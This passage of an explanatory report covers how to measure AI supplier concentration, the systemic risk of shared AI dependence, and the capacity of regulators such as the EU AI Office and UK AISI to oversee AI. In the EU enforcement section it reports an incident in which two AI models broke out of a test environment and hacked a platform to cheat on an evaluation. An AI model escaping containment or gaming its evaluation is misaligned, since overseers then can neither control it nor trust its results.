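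The same concentration score can also mean different things at different layers of the AI market. When a cloud company goes down, its customers lose service within seconds, but when a chip factory stops, existing computers keep running and the shortage builds up over months.

### How concentration could cause a breakdown

The simplest way concentration could lead to a breakdown is shared failure, in which one fault stops many institutions at once. A good indicator would be the share of critical services that would stop if a given company stopped operating, along with how long each service could continue by other means.

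A supplier may also gain power over customers who can't easily leave. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for an AI system and would have to spend $6 million to switch to another. Over a five-year contract, its supplier could charge up to $1.2 million a year more than a rival before switching saved the agency money. This could happen even in a market of fifty suppliers with 2% each, where the HHI is only 200. The relevant indicator is therefore the cost and time of switching. Regulators may face a similar problem, because they can hardly suspend a supplier's service if that would also stop courts and hospitals from working.

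The last danger is that an owner, a government or a hacker who could alter a supplier's widely used model might change thousands of customers' decisions while every system appeared to work normally. AI-enabled coups could exploit this control. Useful indicators, which market share does not capture, would be the number of important decisions that take effect without a human check, the number of people who must approve a change to the model, and whether customers would notice the change.

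### The arithmetic of failing together

Suppose each of 100 agencies has a 1% chance of failing in a year. On average, one will fail each year whether they use separate systems or all depend on one supplier, but the failures will be distributed differently. The table assumes that the separate systems fail independently and that a failure at the shared supplier stops every agency.

| | Separate systems | One shared supplier |
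|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no agency fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that more than ten fail | Less than 1 in 100 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero (0.01¹⁰⁰) | 1% |

If the government has enough emergency staff to pay claims by hand at ten agencies, it can almost certainly cope with failures in the first case. In the second case, it faces a 1% chance each year of a disaster it can't handle.

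Sharing also makes past failures a poor guide to risk. Over ten years, the agencies with separate systems would have about ten failures between them, but those with a shared supplier would have a 90% chance of having none. A forecaster who relied on the agencies' records would probably rate the shared arrangement as safer, even though only that arrangement exposes the country to a total failure.

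Adding a second supplier makes total failure less likely but partial failure more likely. If two independent suppliers each served 50 agencies and each had a 1% chance of failing, the HHI would fall from 10,000 to 5,000. The chance of all 100 agencies failing would drop from 1% to 0.01%, but the chance of at least 50 failing would rise from 1% to about 2%. The second supplier would therefore make the country much safer if it could manage with half its agencies, but would increase the danger otherwise.

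### What regulators have measured

Financial regulators have done some of the most detailed work on measuring these dependencies. The Financial Stability Board proposes indicators for each part of the problem, including these:

| What regulators want to know | Possible indicators |
|---|---|
| How critical is the service? | Number of critical AI applications from outside suppliers; AI suppliers named in banks' recovery plans |
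| How concentrated is supply? | Critical services supported by one supplier or a group of connected suppliers; market shares at each layer |
| How easily could firms switch? | Cost and time of switching; number of competitive suppliers |
| How far could a failure spread? | Share of financial assets owned by firms whose critical operations rely on outside AI |

Few authorities have such data. The Board surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none collected them more often. The Board found little evidence that authorities were studying in depth how easily firms could switch. It also found that firms classify their systems differently. If two banks buy and adapt the same model, one may report it as a supplier's model and the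 other as its own.

Britain has some of the best public data. The 2024 shares come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey it runs with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The 2026 figure comes from the next edition, as reported in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news article that relays Financial Times reporting. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) provides the chip figures.

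| Suppliers | Share | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Top three cloud suppliers to UK financial firms | 73% | 2024 |
| Top three cloud and computing suppliers to UK financial firms | 79% | 2026 |
| Top three model suppliers to UK financial firms | 44% (18% in 2022) | 2024 |
| Top three data suppliers to UK financial firms | 33% | 2024 |
| Nvidia, AI accelerator chips | 86% | 2025 |
| TSMC, manufacture of the most advanced chips | 70% | 2025 |
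| Taiwan, capacity to make advanced chips | 92% | 2025 |

These figures are measured, not modelled, but they have limits. The British shares count the supplier relationships firms reported, so a chatbot for staff may count as much as a system that approves loans. Only about 100 firms completed the whole 2026 survey. A top-three share also leaves the HHI uncertain. With a combined share of 79%, the index could be as low as about 2,100 if the three suppliers are equal in size, or above 6,000 if one has nearly all of that share.

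The importance of the AI systems that suppliers provide matters as well as the suppliers' market share. In 2024, according to the Financial Stability Board, British firms rated only about 16% of their AI uses from outside suppliers as highly important. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that in 2026 outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that dependence tripled. The 2026 survey also found that only 24% of firms understood their suppliers' systems in depth and that 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety.

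Some of this ignorance comes from the structure of the supply chain. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers may keep what they know about a risk confidential, or may not know about it themselves. A risk may also arise when several suppliers' technologies interact, and become apparent only once a customer uses the AI. The paper suggests that regulators hold suppliers responsible as well as users. Microsoft, a major supplier, funded the project.

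The Bank of England has become more concerned about financial firms relying on the same AI suppliers, though it has not concluded that a crisis is close. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, identified reliance on a few providers of models and infrastructure as a possible source of such a threat, according to *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026). A year later, the committee judged that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that put the system at risk, but that this was changing quickly, according to *FPC’s April Warning* (The Corporate Law Journal). That month, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach.

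By November the Bank was also warning that AI agents could make markets more volatile by responding to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). This could happen even without a supplier outage. However, only 2% of the firms in the 2026 survey gave their agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than 10% expected agents to carry out trades within a year.

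### An index of the AI industry's weak points

Some researchers have tried to combine such figures into a single score. Pirrone and colleagues built the AI Industrial Vulnerability Index on the idea that producing advanced models requires five inputs that can't replace one another: computing power, data, talent, capital and energy. They give each a vulnerability score V from 0 to 1 and a weight a, and combine them as

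index = 1 − (1 − V₁)^a₁ × (1 − V₂)^a₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^a₅

If any input has a score of 1, the index is 1, however secure the other inputs are. Several of these scores are square roots of Herfindahl-Hirschman indices (HHIs). The scores for chip manufacturing and AI accelerators correspond to HHIs of about 5,000 and 7,500.

The researchers report an overall score of 0.82, which they call extreme vulnerability. With equal weights, the score falls to 0.55. Most of the underlying data are measurements, but the researchers chose the weights by judgement, with help from an AI model, and call them preliminary. Their calculation also seems to contain an error, since their published component scores and formula give about 0.81 with their chosen weights and 0.59 with equal weights.

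The index is a poor measure of how likely an institution is to lose its AI. Energy has the highest vulnerability score, 0.90, but that score reflects the industry's electricity use and emissions growing faster than the world's, not market concentration. The index also concerns the production of new models, while a benefits agency mainly needs existing ones to keep running. When Pirrone and colleagues left out two of their least certain components, the index reached 1, which in their theory means the industry cannot sustain production. Yet developers have kept releasing more capable models since data collection ended in November 2025.

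### An index of similar behaviour

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, propose an AI Monoculture Index for financial markets. A *monoculture* is a situation in which many institutions rely on the same or very similar systems. Their index multiplies three factors:

index = adoption × similarity of signals × feedback

Adoption, the share of investment institutions that use AI, is about 0.70. Similarity, how closely their systems' signals agree, is about 0.60. Feedback, how strongly AI-influenced prices affect what AI is used to predict, is about 0.28. These estimates give an index of about 0.12.

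Meng and Chen used real data to estimate adoption, similarity and feedback indirectly. They inferred adoption and similarity from a database of 99.5 million investment holdings reported between 2013 and 2024. They based similarity on the finding that returns differed 36% less between pairs of AI-using institutions than between other pairs. They estimated feedback separately, from how long share prices differed from values based on analysts' forecasts, and admit that this may partly reflect ordinary learning by investors.

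The predicted damage comes from a model that multiplies an initial loss by 1 / (1 − r), where r depends on the three factors and on how much trades move prices. With r between 0.15 and 0.35, a loss of $100 million becomes $118 million to $154 million. Nobody has observed AI amplifying losses by that amount. *Algorithmic Intermediation and the International Transmission of U.S. Monetary Policy* (2026) finds that AI adoption raises risk in some market conditions and lowers it in others, so even the direction of the effect is in dispute.

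The Monoculture Index also can't measure the risk of a shared outage. If 100 agencies used the same model to approve benefits, the index would be zero because there would be no market prices to create feedback, even though one fault could stop all of the agencies.

Even the similarity of AI systems is hard to measure objectively. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) found that estimated monoculture could almost disappear depending on the analyst's choices, including how much agreement they expect without it. Suppose two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and give the same answer 90% of the time. If their errors were independent and all questions were equally hard, they would agree on 82%, so they seem too similar. But if both models always get the easiest 80% of questions right and each has a 50% chance on each of the others, independent errors would produce exactly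 90% agreement.

Analysts may also be unable to find out which systems share components. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) therefore suggests measuring shared outcomes, which requires access only to a system's answers. An auditor could give the same 1,000 invented claims to five agencies' systems and count how many claims all five wrongly rejected. This avoids tracing real people across agencies, which privacy rules can make impossible. A high count would be a good reason to demand details of the suppliers.

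### When a few large suppliers may be safer

Small agencies rarely have the money or expertise to protect their own AI systems as well as a large supplier could. A large supplier can also fix a flaw for all its customers at once. The Financial Stability Board says well-resourced suppliers can improve institutions' security and resilience, and that using too many suppliers can make systems too complex to manage.

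A few large companies may also be easier to supervise than hundreds of small vendors, which regulators could hardly watch as closely. In July 2026 the UK Treasury designated the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle as critical third parties, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. This allows three financial regulators to oversee them jointly, though banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers. The Treasury added five more companies in November, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, according to Wraight's *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026).

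How much safer a shared supplier needs to be depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If 100 failures do 100 times as much harm as one, the shared supplier is the better choice if its risk of failure is below the 1% that each agency would face alone. But harm may grow with the square of the number of failures, because agencies that are still working can't help so many others at once. In that case, separate systems would cause an average of 1.99 times the harm of a single failure each year. A shared supplier would cause 10,000 times that harm whenever it failed, so its failure risk would need to be below 0.02%, about a fiftieth of the risk each agency would face alone.

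Similarity itself is not always harmful either. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the use of one algorithm can't be condemned just by comparing it to a single crop that one disease can destroy. It focuses on hiring and casts doubt on the claim that monoculture makes the same people more likely to be rejected by every employer. But *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that a shared algorithm can make a group's decisions worse overall, even if it is more accurate than the alternative for each member alone and nothing unexpected happens. A supplier's accuracy for one customer is therefore not enough to show that everyone should use it.

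### What outages show about recovery

Real outages suggest that the all-or-nothing example is too simple. The cyberattack on Conduent affected only four of the many US states that used its benefits technology. Customers of one company may use different software or data centres. A forecaster who counted every customer as exposed would have overestimated how far the failure would spread.

Customers may not recover as soon as a supplier fixes its fault. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within an hour and a half, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, and some organisations took days to recover.

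This distinction can matter more than the number of institutions affected. Suppose a fault stops 100 agencies. If the supplier can repair it centrally in a day, the agencies lose 100 agency-days of service. If technicians must visit each agency and can restore only five a day, the last agency will wait 20 days and the total loss will be 1,050 agency-days. Forecasters should therefore record who would make the repair and how many agencies they could restore at once.

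A backup supplier may also be less useful than it looks. Suppose the largest AI supplier handles 60% of the work and a rival handles the other 40%, with room to increase its own workload by a fifth. One agency could easily switch to the rival. But if the larger supplier failed, the rival could take on only 8 of the 60 percentage points, or 13% of the displaced work. Surveys of whether individual agencies could switch would miss this shortfall, because every agency might correctly answer yes. If the failure were in a cloud service that both suppliers use, the rival could not take on any of the work.

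Outages can reveal dependence that doesn't appear in contracts. The Financial Stability Board cites a 2024 working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, which found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, price variation and the gap between buying and selling prices. The finding suggests that many investors were using the chatbot, perhaps without any formal arrangement between their firms and OpenAI, but it doesn't show that an outage could cause a financial crisis.

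AI can also fail without an outage. Shelby describes a lending model that gradually becomes less accurate as a bank gains new kinds of customers. The model still answers every application on time, so a monitor that checks only whether it is running will report no problem. If a supplier changed a model and caused similar errors at 100 agencies, the agencies might all make bad decisions for months before anyone considered switching. Recovery would then also require finding and correcting those decisions.

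### No forecasting record yet

No published study appears to have tested whether a measure of AI concentration can forecast later institutional failures. The Financial Stability Board has proposed indicators, the British surveys cover a few points in time, and Pirrone and colleagues have calculated their index for a single date. Meng and Chen checked parts of their theory against past investment data and used simulations to generate further predictions, but they have not shown that a rise in their index predicts a crash.

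A direct test would take a long time. One hundred agencies that share a supplier provide only one independent chance each year to observe a total failure. If there were 20 separate suppliers, each with a 1% annual risk of total failure, researchers would see one such failure every five years on average. Collecting 20 cases would take a century, and the technology would have changed many times by then.

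It would be much quicker to test forecasts of how far an outage will spread. Before an outage, researchers could publish a map of which agencies depend on each supplier and how long each agency could work without it. Suppose the map shows that a certain cloud failure would stop 40 agencies. If the cloud then fails and stops 30 of those agencies and 10 others, the map's precision and recall are both 75%. Even a short outage would test the map, and researchers could then look for hidden dependencies at the 10 agencies it missed.

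## Can the capacity to oversee AI be measured?

A map of dependencies helps only if someone has the authority and skill to act on it. Researchers can measure much of the capacity to oversee AI, but most published figures cover legal powers and staff. Few measure how often an oversight body finds a real problem or how quickly it gets it fixed.

### Six parts that can each fail

An oversight body needs legal power and access to AI systems to see what the systems and their makers do. It needs skilled staff and independence to judge what it sees, and it must be able to enforce its decisions in order to correct problems. It must also do all this quickly enough to matter. For each of these requirements, an analyst can look for an indicator of form, which records whether a rule or resource exists, and an indicator of performance, which records what happens when the body has to use it.

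| Part | Indicator of form | Indicator of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A law lets the body demand information from developers | Share of serious incidents it had the authority to investigate |
| Access to systems | A law or agreement provides for testing before release | Share of major models it tested before release |
| Skilled staff | Number of technical posts filled | Share of planted faults that staff found |
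| Speed | A deadline for finishing reviews | Days from a model's release to a published assessment |
| Independence | A law protects the body's head from dismissal | Share of critical findings published without outside changes |
| Ability to enforce | A law allows fines or bans | Share of orders that developers obeyed on time |

Indicators of form are easy to collect because most of them are in laws and annual reports. Measuring performance usually requires a test. For example, an outside tester could hide 20 faults in copies of AI systems and ask the oversight body to review them. If the reviewers find 14, their recall is 70%. If they also find 35 real faults, and the planted faults were about as hard to find as real ones, the systems probably contained about 50 real faults, of which the reviewers missed 15. The tester should include some fault-free systems, or reviewers who flag everything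 will score 100%. A single test gives only a rough estimate, since finding 14 of 20 planted faults gives a 95% confidence interval for recall of 46% to 88%.

Averaging the six parts into one score would hide the most important failures. Suppose a body corrects a dangerous fault only if all six parts work. If each part works 90% of the time, independently, the body corrects 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of faults. If five parts always work and the sixth works 10% of the time, the body corrects only 10% of faults, although the average score falls only from 90% to 85%.

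Multiplying the parts can underestimate capacity, however, because one part sometimes makes up for another. A developer may voluntarily give access to a body with no legal power, and bad publicity may change the behavior of a company that nobody can fine. It is therefore safer to report the parts separately and note which weaknesses another part can make up for.

### When reviews arrive faster than staff can finish them

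A body's speed depends on its workload as well as its staff. Suppose it can finish 10 reviews a month. If 8 cases arrive each month, a case takes half a month on average from arrival to completion. If 9.5 arrive, it takes two months. Both figures come from the formula for the simplest kind of queue:

average time = 1 / (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of reviews the body can finish in a month of continuous work, and λ is the number of cases that arrive in a month.

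| Cases arriving per month | Share of capacity | Average time to finish a case | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 months | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 months | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 month | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 months | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 months | 99 |
| 12 | 120% | Grows without end | Rises by about 2 a month |

Delays build up even when an oversight body can handle more work than it receives on average, because it can't save the idle hours of a quiet week for a busy one. The closer the workload comes to capacity, the less spare time there is to clear the backlog after each busy spell.

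The formula assumes that cases arrive at random at a steady average rate, and that one team handles them one at a time and never drops any. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are fairly short and a few are very long. If every review took the same time, the average with 9.5 arrivals would be just over one month instead of two. If cases came in bursts, perhaps because several developers released models in the same week, the average would be more than two months. These are long-run averages, and a new body that starts with no backlog would have shorter delays for its first year or more, so short delays early on don't prove that it has enough capacity.

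A staff count can therefore give the wrong impression. Suppose Body A has 20 reviewers, can finish 10 reviews a month and receives 9.5. Body B has 10 reviewers, can finish 5 and receives 3. A case takes two months at A and half a month at B, although A has twice the staff. The same formula, written another way, shows why:

average time = average length of one review / (1 − workload / capacity)

A is working at 95% of its capacity, so a case takes 20 times as long as the review itself. B is working at 60%, so a case takes only 2.5 times as long.

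The ratio of workload to capacity can also give warning before delays become serious. If arrivals start at 8 a month and grow by 5% a month, they will exceed a monthly capacity of 10 in less than five months. Recruiting and training specialists could easily take longer than that. An overloaded body can always review the most dangerous models first, but the other cases will then pile up, and some of them may turn out to be dangerous too.

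### Measuring a whole society

Even a quick and skilful regulator will miss some dangers, so the rest of society needs to be able to withstand them. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to measure whether it can. Their framework sorts a country's indicators into three groups:

- *Vulnerability* covers background conditions that make a society more susceptible to harm. This is narrower than vulnerability in the risk formula, which also includes weak oversight.
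- *Coping capacity* covers the resources and systems that help a society respond and recover immediately after a shock.
- *Adaptive capacity* covers policies and other measures that reduce a risk, or prepare for it, over the medium to long term.

Gandhi and colleagues illustrate the framework with two kinds of attack that AI might make easier.

| | Cyberattacks | Chemical and biological attacks |
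|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health; hospital capacity; presence of extremist groups; availability of weapons materials |
| Coping capacity | Tracking of and response to incidents; number of security professionals; share of users who install security updates | Emergency plans; training for medics and first responders; stockpiles of medical supplies |
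| Adaptive capacity | Supply of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA; equipment standards; sharing of information about threats |

National income, tax revenue as a share of GDP, and the impartiality of public officials are among the vulnerability indicators that apply to both. The data can come from official statistics or from questionnaires that officials or outside experts fill in.

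When Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, they did not give the country an overall score. They had not defined an adequate level of resilience or collected the same data for other countries, so they could not tell whether Australia's figures were good enough. Many of their sources were rankings, including the Global Health Security Index, which they relied on for biological risks. Even a country that ranks fifth in the world may be unable to handle an attack if every country is badly prepared.

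Several of the Australian figures are hard to interpret even as comparisons. Australia ranked fifth in the world for health system capacity but had only 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people. The average for the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, was 4.6, according to a different source. About 31% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had experienced cyberattacks, compared with an OECD average of 20%. That could mean that attackers target Australia more, or that its businesses are better at noticing attacks. The researchers estimated the number of security professionals from the 1.8 million Australian developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but many programmers know little about security.

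The trial also found a gap between capacity on paper and in practice. Australia scored 100% on the health index for real-time disease surveillance and reporting, yet in a survey of six Queensland hospitals, only two had trained for a chemical or biological emergency in the previous 12 months. Six hospitals are too few to judge a country by, but a national version of the survey would reveal more about Australia's readiness than another ranking.

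The trial still suggested that Australia could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could be used in chemical or biological weapons, the government's own cybersecurity, and its cyber workforce.

An analyst can set a baseline by starting from a specific emergency. Suppose an attack disables 40 benefits agencies, a repair team needs four days to restore each one, and claimants can't go more than eight days without money. Each team can restore two agencies in time, so the country needs 20 teams. If it has only 12, 16 agencies will still be down after eight days, whatever the country's rank in the world. The baseline depends on how bad an attack the analyst assumes, but other people can see that assumption and challenge it.

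The framework doesn't yet cover loss of control over AI systems. Gandhi and colleagues considered including it but thought the definitions were too undeveloped to support a measure of society's capacity.

### From countries to companies

A later version, *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), covers part of this gap by looking at the companies that supply AI agents. It uses 16 indicators to assess how a company's decisions affect society's ability to withstand failures. Four concern vulnerability, such as how much an agent may do without human approval, and four concern coping capacity, such as whether a user can stop an agent or reconstruct what it did. The other eight concern adaptive capacity, including outside testing and public incident reports.

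Simons and colleagues tried the indicators on Microsoft, partly because it publishes an unusually large amount about AI governance. They searched 21 public documents for 306 keywords, read the passages they found, and kept 142 that matched an indicator. Microsoft's documents were strongest on subjects that also help sell its products, such as controls on agents' identities and permissions, capability tests, and security software. They were weaker on commitments that could cost the company money, such as emergency shutdowns, compensation for people harmed by agents, and disclosure of incidents. Simons and colleagues suspect that other companies with similar incentives would show the same pattern, but a study of one company can't confirm this.

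The number of matching passages was a poor guide to the strength of a commitment. Risk thresholds had the most matches (25), yet Microsoft had not ruled out deploying models in its highest risk category, saying only that they would face "further review and mitigations". Error correction had 15, but "remediation" in these documents generally meant fixing security problems, not compensating anyone.

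The passages are also hard to judge. The study's discussion says the documents did not cover rapid intervention, but its detailed results list Microsoft software that detects and stops agents' risky actions. The researchers may have meant only that they found no commitment to an emergency shutdown. Independent coders have not yet checked whether they would classify the passages the same way.

The study also measures only what Microsoft disclosed. The company might have a shutdown system that it doesn't describe in public, or describe a safeguard that its customers rarely switch on, so Simons and colleagues don't treat the results as a verified assessment of Microsoft. They suggest checking whether companies that do well on particular indicators have fewer or less severe incidents. Until someone does this, the indicators can be used to identify missing promises but not to judge which promises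 matter most.

### Power without access, and access without power

Oversight bodies vary greatly in strength. The strongest on paper is the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. On 2 August 2026, the office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office can demand information, evaluate a model with access to its source code, and make a developer restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

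The office quickly used the mildest of these powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A harder test will be whether a developer hands over a model or obeys an order to withdraw one.

Counting fines would be a poor way to judge the office. In the first year of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms, the Commission opened several investigations but issued no fines. Christoph argues that the investigations alone made platforms take the law more seriously. A regulator may issue no fines because it is idle or because companies are obeying it. The share of orders that companies obey on time would help distinguish the two.

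An incident in July showed how late the EU could learn of a serious problem. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, to cheat on an evaluation. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had found out from a company blog post. The incident was not a fair test of the office's enforcement powers, which had not yet taken effect. But the number of days between the next such incident and the office's first reliable information about it would be a good measure of performance.

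The office's powers over developers also do little about a benefits agency that uses AI badly. Much of that oversight falls to national regulators. 高 reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission that they had set up the required contact point. The EU's rules on high-risk AI systems, which cover decisions about public benefits, will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

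Britain has the opposite combination. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can't legally compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Yet AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and got early access to GPT-6.2 Astra. The number of vulnerabilities found is better evidence of skill than any staff figure, but it doesn't show how many AISI missed. Testing AISI with planted faults could help estimate that.

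A developer with something to hide has the strongest reason to refuse access, so goodwill is most likely to fail when oversight matters most. A forecaster should therefore treat AISI's access as less durable than a legal right, even if it currently produces better results. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in October the government was planning changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents.

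### How many people is enough?

Even a simple count of staff at the EU AI Office can be uncertain. In July, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the office had 145 staff, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. Two days earlier, Stan had counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that a Commission reply to a member of the European Parliament put the safety unit at over 40 people, most with technical backgrounds.

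Soares explains that the Commission had also proposed 38 additional employees, subject to the 2027 budget. A day later, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reported a new team of 38. An analyst who counted the proposed posts as filled could put the safety team at 76, twice its actual size.

How much work these people have is more important. If four of them take two months to evaluate a model, nine teams of four could finish 4.5 evaluations a month. That would be enough if developers released three important models or updates a month, but not six. Staff who also write guidance and answer companies' questions would finish fewer. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Whether that is too many or too few depends on how many models there are by then and how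 long each evaluation takes.

Oversight bodies also compete for the same specialists. Around the start of 2025, the AI Office had only about 30 people implementing the AI Act, while AISI had more than 150 staff, according to Voss, a member of the European Parliament. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that at least two of the EU office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. Even two departures can matter, because a small team can lose much of its ability to test one kind of danger when a single expert leaves. It would therefore be useful to count the people able to do each essential task as well as the total staff.

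The US centre that tests AI models receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Until recently it was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

### Who controls the overseers?

The American centre's independence is also in doubt. The Associated Press reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff at the centre, which is part of the Commerce Department, had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader after one director lost the job within days and the next resigned within months. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

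Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because the arrangement might strengthen enforcement but weaken independence. If the centre began publishing again, outsiders could compare its criticisms of politically favoured companies with its criticisms of others. They currently can't check even the testing rules, because the White House has not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

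In June a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing it could make the centre more secure and would improve an indicator of form, but would not by itself stop political pressure on staff. Britain's AI Security Institute is not fully independent of government either. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also has an interest in the growth of Britain's AI industry.

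Private auditors avoid some political pressure but may face commercial pressure. In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month to monitor the safety of their models. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must also form an internal team to do the same, but there is no penalty for missing the deadline. The deadline is part of a non-binding accord with the White House, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews. They may therefore hire auditors before agreeing on the standards to audit against.

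An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient. The agencies that rated mortgage securities AAA faced the same conflict, because the banks selling the securities paid them. By January a forecaster will be able to record whether all six companies have hired an auditor, but this will reveal little about oversight. The forecaster would learn more from knowing what share of each auditor's income comes from the company it audits, whether the company can dismiss it after a bad report, and whether it may publish its findings or take them to a regulator.

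### When institutions improve only the score

Once a score affects money or reputation, an institution may find it easier to raise the score than to improve what it measures. Economists call this Goodhart's law. In an extreme example, Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had installed software in millions of diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and reduce pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

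An oversight body could improve its figures without cheating so openly. Suppose eight of its ten cases are easy and take 5 days each, and the other two are hard and take 90 days each, for an average of 22 days. If it shelves the two hard cases indefinitely, its average for finished cases falls to 5 days, although it is no longer doing its most important work. A company could do better in a keyword search by publishing more documents that mention human oversight, and a government could rename existing jobs as AI safety posts.

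Some of these tricks have simple remedies. A body that reports its average speed should also report how many cases are open and how old the oldest is. An outside auditor could reopen a random sample of closed cases to check whether staff are closing them too easily. If 10 of 100 sampled cases were wrongly closed, about 200 of the body's 2,000 closed cases probably were too, with a 95% interval of roughly 100 to 350. The auditor should choose the sample only after the cases are closed, so staff can't give them special care.

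Unannounced exercises are harder to prepare for. In 2015, according to news reports, undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security got fake explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The airports had scanners, written procedures and trained staff, so they would have looked well protected on indicators of form. For AI, a tester could invent a safety incident with a developer's agreement, report it through the EU AI Office's new whistleblower tool, and record how many days the office took to contact the developer.

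Comparing exercises with and without notice can also show how much of a score comes from preparation. If a benefits agency pays 90 of 100 claims by hand when it knows the date and 40 when it doesn't, a forecaster should use the 40. The tester needs to vary the exercises, because staff who face the same one every year will learn to pass it without becoming better at anything else. It also helps not to cut the agency's budget after one bad result, since cuts would encourage managers to find out the date in advance.

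Exercises take up some of the capacity they measure. If a body can finish 10 reviews a month and receives 8 real cases, adding one realistic test case a month doubles its average time per case from half a month to a month. If it receives 9.5 real cases, the added test case would exceed its capacity, and the backlog would grow indefinitely. An overloaded body therefore needs more reviewers before it can run frequent tests. Until then, random checks by outsiders on its finished work are safer.

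## How can both kinds of evidence enter one forecast?

Forecasters can let structure set a starting probability and then let actor-level signals update it. A lasting weakness, such as an agency's inability to pay claims by hand, helps show how often agencies of that kind fail. A new event, such as a criminal gang probing the agency's network, then moves the figure up. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the move:

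odds after the signal = odds before × (chance of the signal before a failure / chance of the signal in a quiet year)

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is the same as odds of 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, 4% of weak agencies and 0.5% of strong ones fail each year. An actor-level signal appears before 60% of failures and in 10% of years without a failure, so seeing it multiplies the odds of failure by six.

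| | 1,000 weak agencies | 1,000 strong agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in a year | 40 | 5 |
| Failures that follow a signal | 24 | 3 |
| False alarms | 96 | 99.5 |
| Chance of failure after a signal | 20% | 2.9% |
| Chance of failure without one | 1.8% | 0.2% |

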